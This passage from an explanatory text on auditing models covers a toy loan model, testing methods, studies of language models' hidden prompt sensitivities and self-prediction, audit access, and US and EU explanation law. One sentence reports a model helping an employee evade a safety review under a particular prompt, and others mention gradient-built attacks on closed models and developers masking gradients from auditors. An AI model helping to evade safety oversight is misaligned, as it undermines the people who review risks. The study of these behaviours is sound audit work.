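where a and b are two of the inputs. For example, a might record a recent change of job and b another open loan application. The other 18 inputs have no effect. The auditor doesn't know the formula and wants to find every input, or combination of inputs, that can raise the probability of rejection above 0.5. The audit starts from a record with all 20 inputs off.

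| Test | Runs of the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Zero for all 20 inputs |
| Each input alone | 21, including the starting record | 0.0025 every time |
| Every pair | 190 more | 0.9975 for a and b, 0.0025 for the other 189 pairs |
| Every group of three | 1,140 more | 0.9975 for the 18 groups that contain a and b |
| Every combination | 1,048,576 in total | 0.9975 for the 262,144 that contain a and b |

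The gradient is zero because the slope for a is proportional to b, the slope for b is proportional to a, and both inputs are 0 in this record. Differentiating the raw score, 12ab − 6, instead of the probability doesn't help, since that gradient is also zero here. Changing one input at a time correctly shows that neither a nor b has any effect alone. Testing pairs of inputs then finds the rule, after 211 runs in total.

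Second derivatives would also reveal this particular formula, because the Hessian of the raw score has an entry of 12 for a and b. But a ReLU network could compute the raw score as 24·max(0, a + b − 1.5) − 6, which gives the same output for every application. At the starting record, the ReLU is off, so all the second derivatives are zero.

Starting from other records makes the rule easier to find. If a is on, switching on b alone raises the probability from 0.0025 to 0.9975. If both are on, switching off either one lowers it again. So testing single changes works from any record in which a or b is on. If a and b are independent and each is on in half of the records, the chance that five random records all lack both is about 1 in 1,000, and testing every single change from all five takes 105 runs. If each is on in only 1% of records, that chance is about 90%, and testing pairs is better.

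The auditor could also switch on all 20 inputs at once, see that the model rejects the application, and then switch the inputs off one at a time, restoring any whose removal leads to approval. After 22 runs, including the one on the starting record, only a and b remain on. This method works only if switching on more inputs never cancels a rejection. If a third input, such as a guarantor, overrode the rule, the model would approve the application with everything switched on, and the auditor would have no rejection to start from.

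The audit report should state that the auditor started from one record and tested changing each input alone and every pair of inputs together. Those tests could not have found a rule that takes effect only when three inputs change together. Testing every group of three would cover that case, but not a rule that requires four changes.

If a model has 20 yes/no inputs, the auditor can test every combination. At 1,000 runs per second, this takes about 17 minutes and gives a complete description of the decision rule. The same search with 40 inputs would take about 35 years.

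### What random testing proves

Random testing estimates how often a model fails in use. Suppose the auditor draws n applications at random from the population of interest and none of them fails. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^n. For 3,000 tests and a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.01% requires about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test in 3,000 fails, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

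A failure rate below 0.1% can still affect many people. Suppose that the auditor counts any probability of rejection above 0.5 as a failure, and that a and b are each on for 1% of the lender's applicants, independently. Both are on for one applicant in 10,000, so an auditor who runs 3,000 random tests has a 74% chance of finding no failures. The failure rate would indeed be below the 0.1% limit, but the rule would still reject about 100 people in every million.

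The limit also applies only to the population the auditor sampled. If the lender started accepting applications from a broker, and each input was on for 30% of that broker's clients, the failure rate among them would be 9%, or 90 times the limit. The auditor also needs a new sample after the model is retrained, even if the applicants stay the same.

Only random draws count towards the 3,000. An auditor who picks unusual cases by hand, or uses gradients to search for them, may find failures much faster, and each one is real. But when such a search finds nothing, the formula doesn't apply, because the cases don't represent the population. An auditor should therefore use a targeted search to find out what can go wrong and a random sample to estimate how often it does.

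### Formal verification

Formal verification proves a limit on a model's output for every input in a region. A simple version calculates the lowest and highest values that each unit in a network could take, starting with the inputs and working towards the output.

The ReLU version of the loan model has a raw score of 24·max(0, a + b − 1.5) − 6. If b is 0 and a is anywhere between 0 and 1, the sum inside the ReLU is between −1.5 and −0.5, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the raw score is always −6. This proves that the model gives a rejection probability of 0.0025 to all 524,288 combinations with b off. If b can also be anywhere between 0 and 1, the sum is between −1.5 and 0.5 and the raw score is between −6 and 6, so the calculation cannot rule out a rejection.

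The limits can be much wider than the true range. Suppose two units both compute max(0, x) and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but the simple method treats the units as independent, so for x between 0 and 1 it gives a range from −1 to 1. More precise verifiers keep track of how units are related, or split the problem into cases. Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of possible cases, so 20 such units can produce more than a million. Verifiers can often discard many cases at once, but on a hard problem they may run out of time without an answer.

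Model size is therefore a serious obstacle to verification. By the early 2020s, verifiers could handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually for very small changes to one image. The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, in some tests that let only a few pixels change. The language models in the rest of this section have billions of parameters, and one has 397 billion. A useful region of prompts is also hard to define, because "every polite way of asking this question" has no lowest and highest value, as a range of incomes does.

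### Paired prompts

For language models, the most direct test is to change one part of a prompt and compare many responses to each version.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that automates this test. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second language model looks for unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments to find its cause. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes.

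In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the investigating model renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Other neutral names also suppressed the mistake, while "upper" and "lower" triggered it, which supports the explanation that Gemma relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

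Other investigations found causes that a reader might easily miss. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When this was replaced with "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Another model helped an employee evade a safety review when instructed to be "direct, honest, and bold", but not without that instruction.

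An investigation costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus as the investigator and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured changes as the evidence, and the written explanations as possibly incomplete or partly wrong. They filter out edits that change several things at once, because an auditor could not tell which change mattered.

Thirty responses are enough to detect large effects but not small ones, because the standard error of the difference between two rates can be as high as 13 percentage points. To build a test set, Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as having an effect if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. An auditor looking for a 5-point difference in how a model treats two groups would need thousands of responses or many different prompts. An auditor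 who tries 100 edits should repeat the most striking ones with new responses, because about five would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if none had a real effect.

### Predicting the result from activations

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that read a model's activations help predict the effect of an edit. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some tests, Claude could also use a tool that answers questions about activations, one that describes them in words, or one that breaks them down into features.

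None of the tools improved the predictions, and this was also true with two other predicting models. The tools' outputs usually covered both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions from the tool that produces them explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6%.

This result doesn't apply to activation patching. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because patching would have come close to running the experiment. An auditor who can test the actual edit has no reason to accept that restriction.

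### Following a prompt change through a fixed response

Comparing complete responses shows whether a prompt change matters, but not where in the response its effect begins, because two responses can differ in wording and structure even when the prompt is the same. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the response fixed. The method runs the model on the same response under both prompts and compares its probabilities for the next word at each point. For example, if the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 under the first prompt and 0.8 under the second, the prompt change has raised it by 0.2 at that point.

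In one application of the method, the model read stories about ethical disputes and had to decide whether each story's author was in the wrong. The second prompt added the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

| Model | Accuracy without the suggestion | Accuracy with it | Responses that mention the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.2% | 72.6% | At least 4 of 500 |
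| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.3% | 62.5% | At least 113 of 500 |

An auditor who only read the models' written reasoning would usually have missed the suggestion's influence. More answers may have changed than the drops in accuracy show, because the suggestion can change some wrong answers to right ones.

To locate the influence, Im and colleagues trained a small network to edit the model's activations so that its next-word probabilities under one prompt matched those under the other. They used integrated gradients to rank the edits by importance, and tested the rankings by removing edits one at a time. The rankings agreed fairly well with the measured effects, with a median correlation of 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53.

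Many of the most important edits were at spaces, line breaks, punctuation and the words of the question. Im and colleagues checked this by patching the original model's activations at those positions, without the trained network. This removed 16.2% of the difference between the two sets of next-word probabilities in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Those reductions were between 2.3 and 8.1 times as large as the ones from patching the same number of random positions, so these positions carry part of the influence, but only part.

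A fixed response also hides some of the effect of a prompt change. In normal use, a small change in probability near the start can lead the model to choose a different word and then write a very different answer. An auditor should therefore use this method to locate an effect and use new responses to measure its overall size.

### Asking the model

An auditor could ask a language model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested this on seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had only two to four inputs, so the researchers could collect a model's predictions for every combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. They then asked the model to alter a case so that its prediction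 would change, and asked for its prediction on the altered case in a new conversation.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for any change that would work, the models usually succeeded, but their changes were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, yet on the heart disease task it overshot the nearest successful change by an average of half the range of the data. When it had to make the model predict an expensive house, it chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors 46% of the time. Across all models and tasks, only 2.89% of the answers were the smallest change that worked.

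When asked for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, the models often changed the input too little. On the income task, the share of answers that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Averaged over all tasks, 14.9% of answers were exactly right. An applicant who made the suggested change would often be refused again.

In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the unsuccessful changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task, so unstable predictions do not explain most of the failures. Telling another model to predict its own behaviour step by step raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but an auditor can check any model's answer by running the altered case.

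### Training models to predict interventions

Training can make a model much better at predicting its own behaviour. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the results of two kinds of experiment on the original Qwen3-8B. They patched activations while the model completed a statement of fact, and they removed a hint, such as "Hint: A", from a multiple-choice question. A prediction counted as correct only if it got both right: whether the output would change and what the new output would be.

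| Model making the prediction | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same task | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has some access to its own workings that other models lack, because Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour better than Llama did. Karvonen and colleagues looked for the same advantage in predictions about CHIVE's more varied edits and did not find it. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict the other model as well as that model predicted itself. The studies used different tasks, so both results could be right.

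Karvonen and colleagues also found that their training carried over to kinds of prompts it had not targeted, including questions with hints. However, the trained models did not quite match Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations without special training. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. On new cases, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the specific claims in the explanations were often wrong.

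Even on the hint task, about one in six of the trained model's predictions was wrong, and an auditor can test the effect of removing the hint in a single run. These predictions are therefore most useful for suggesting experiments. Li and colleagues advise checking them with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### How much access an auditor needs

Most of these tests require only black-box access, or the ability to run the model. With it, an auditor can change inputs singly or in pairs, sample inputs at random and compare paired prompts. Gradients, activation patching and most formal verification require white-box access, or access to the model's internals.

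*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that serious audits need white-box access. A major reason is that gradients help auditors find rare failures. In image classifiers, an auditor can follow the gradient to an altered image that the model gets wrong, which is much more effective than trying changes blindly. For text, gradients can still help to shortlist the word swaps to test. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of openly available models to find prompts, then trying those prompts on the closed models.

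Casper and colleagues want auditors to use gradients to find inputs on which a model fails. The auditor can then confirm each failure by running the model on that input. But a developer can make a model's gradients uninformative without changing its outputs, so an auditor should never clear a model on the basis of small gradients alone.

Casper and colleagues also argue that internal access can provide evidence that a failure will not happen. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against tailoring than a set of examples in which the answers looked the same. But if a classifier could predict this, it would prove little, because a model can represent a user's politics without using that information in its answers.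 The auditor would still need to compare the model's answers to paired prompts that differ only in the user's stated politics.

A finite number of runs cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The 95% limit from random testing, for example, assumes that future cases will resemble the sample. The 20-input loan model is an exception because the auditor can try every possible input.

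*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It gives two advantages of black-box tests: they work for any kind of model, and their results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. The second advantage depends on testing the system that people use. A lender might add rules after the model's output, or a company might put hidden instructions before a user's prompt, and the version the auditor tests needs to include them.

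Developers worry that white-box access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through a remote interface without copying the model, or work on site at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do. They also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. For the loan model, a list of the fields the software calculates from others would keep the auditor from testing impossible records.

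### What US law requires lenders to explain

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This duty comes from Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. The lender cannot simply state that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

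The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. The commentary doesn't require a particular method for choosing the reasons, but it describes two acceptable ones. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who narrowly passed, and the other with the average among all applicants. The lender then lists the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

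For a scorecard that adds up points, this is an attribution with average applicants as the baseline. Suppose the pass mark is 55, and an applicant gets 20 points for income and 5 for length of residence. Applicants who score exactly 55 average 30 for income and 25 for residence. Her shortfalls are 10 and 20, so the notice lists residence first. But raising her residence points to the average would bring her total to only 45, and the lender would still refuse her. The notice gives the correct reasons for the refusal, but it doesn't show what would change the decision.

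When the loan model with the hidden pair rejects an applicant, a and b are both principal reasons, and switching off either one would reverse the decision. If the model instead rejected anyone with a or b, an auditor would have to switch off both together to check the reasons given to an applicant who had both, as in the earlier example where either input was enough.

In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB applied these requirements to artificial intelligence and stated that lenders could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately describe why the model refused someone. The CFPB withdrew that circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The regulation and its commentary still require specific and accurate reasons, whatever kind of model the lender uses.

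The July 21, 2026 changes to Regulation B removed the "effects test", according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group more than others. An auditor can still measure whether a model's use of postcodes leads to more refusals for one ethnic group, but that difference alone no longer breaches Regulation B. The changes Cooley lists do not affect the duty to give reasons.

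### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The right applies when a decision has legal effects or affects a person in a similarly significant way, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system, such as a lender, must give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those for detecting fraud.

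The article doesn't require gradients, attribution scores or a counterfactual explanation. A description of the system's role could include whether a member of staff reviewed its output. An auditor can't learn this by testing the model. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, so lenders should check the current text for the dates that apply to them.

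The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. In a February 2025 judgment about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a mathematical formula alone is not a sufficient explanation. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can work that out by running its model on the altered data.
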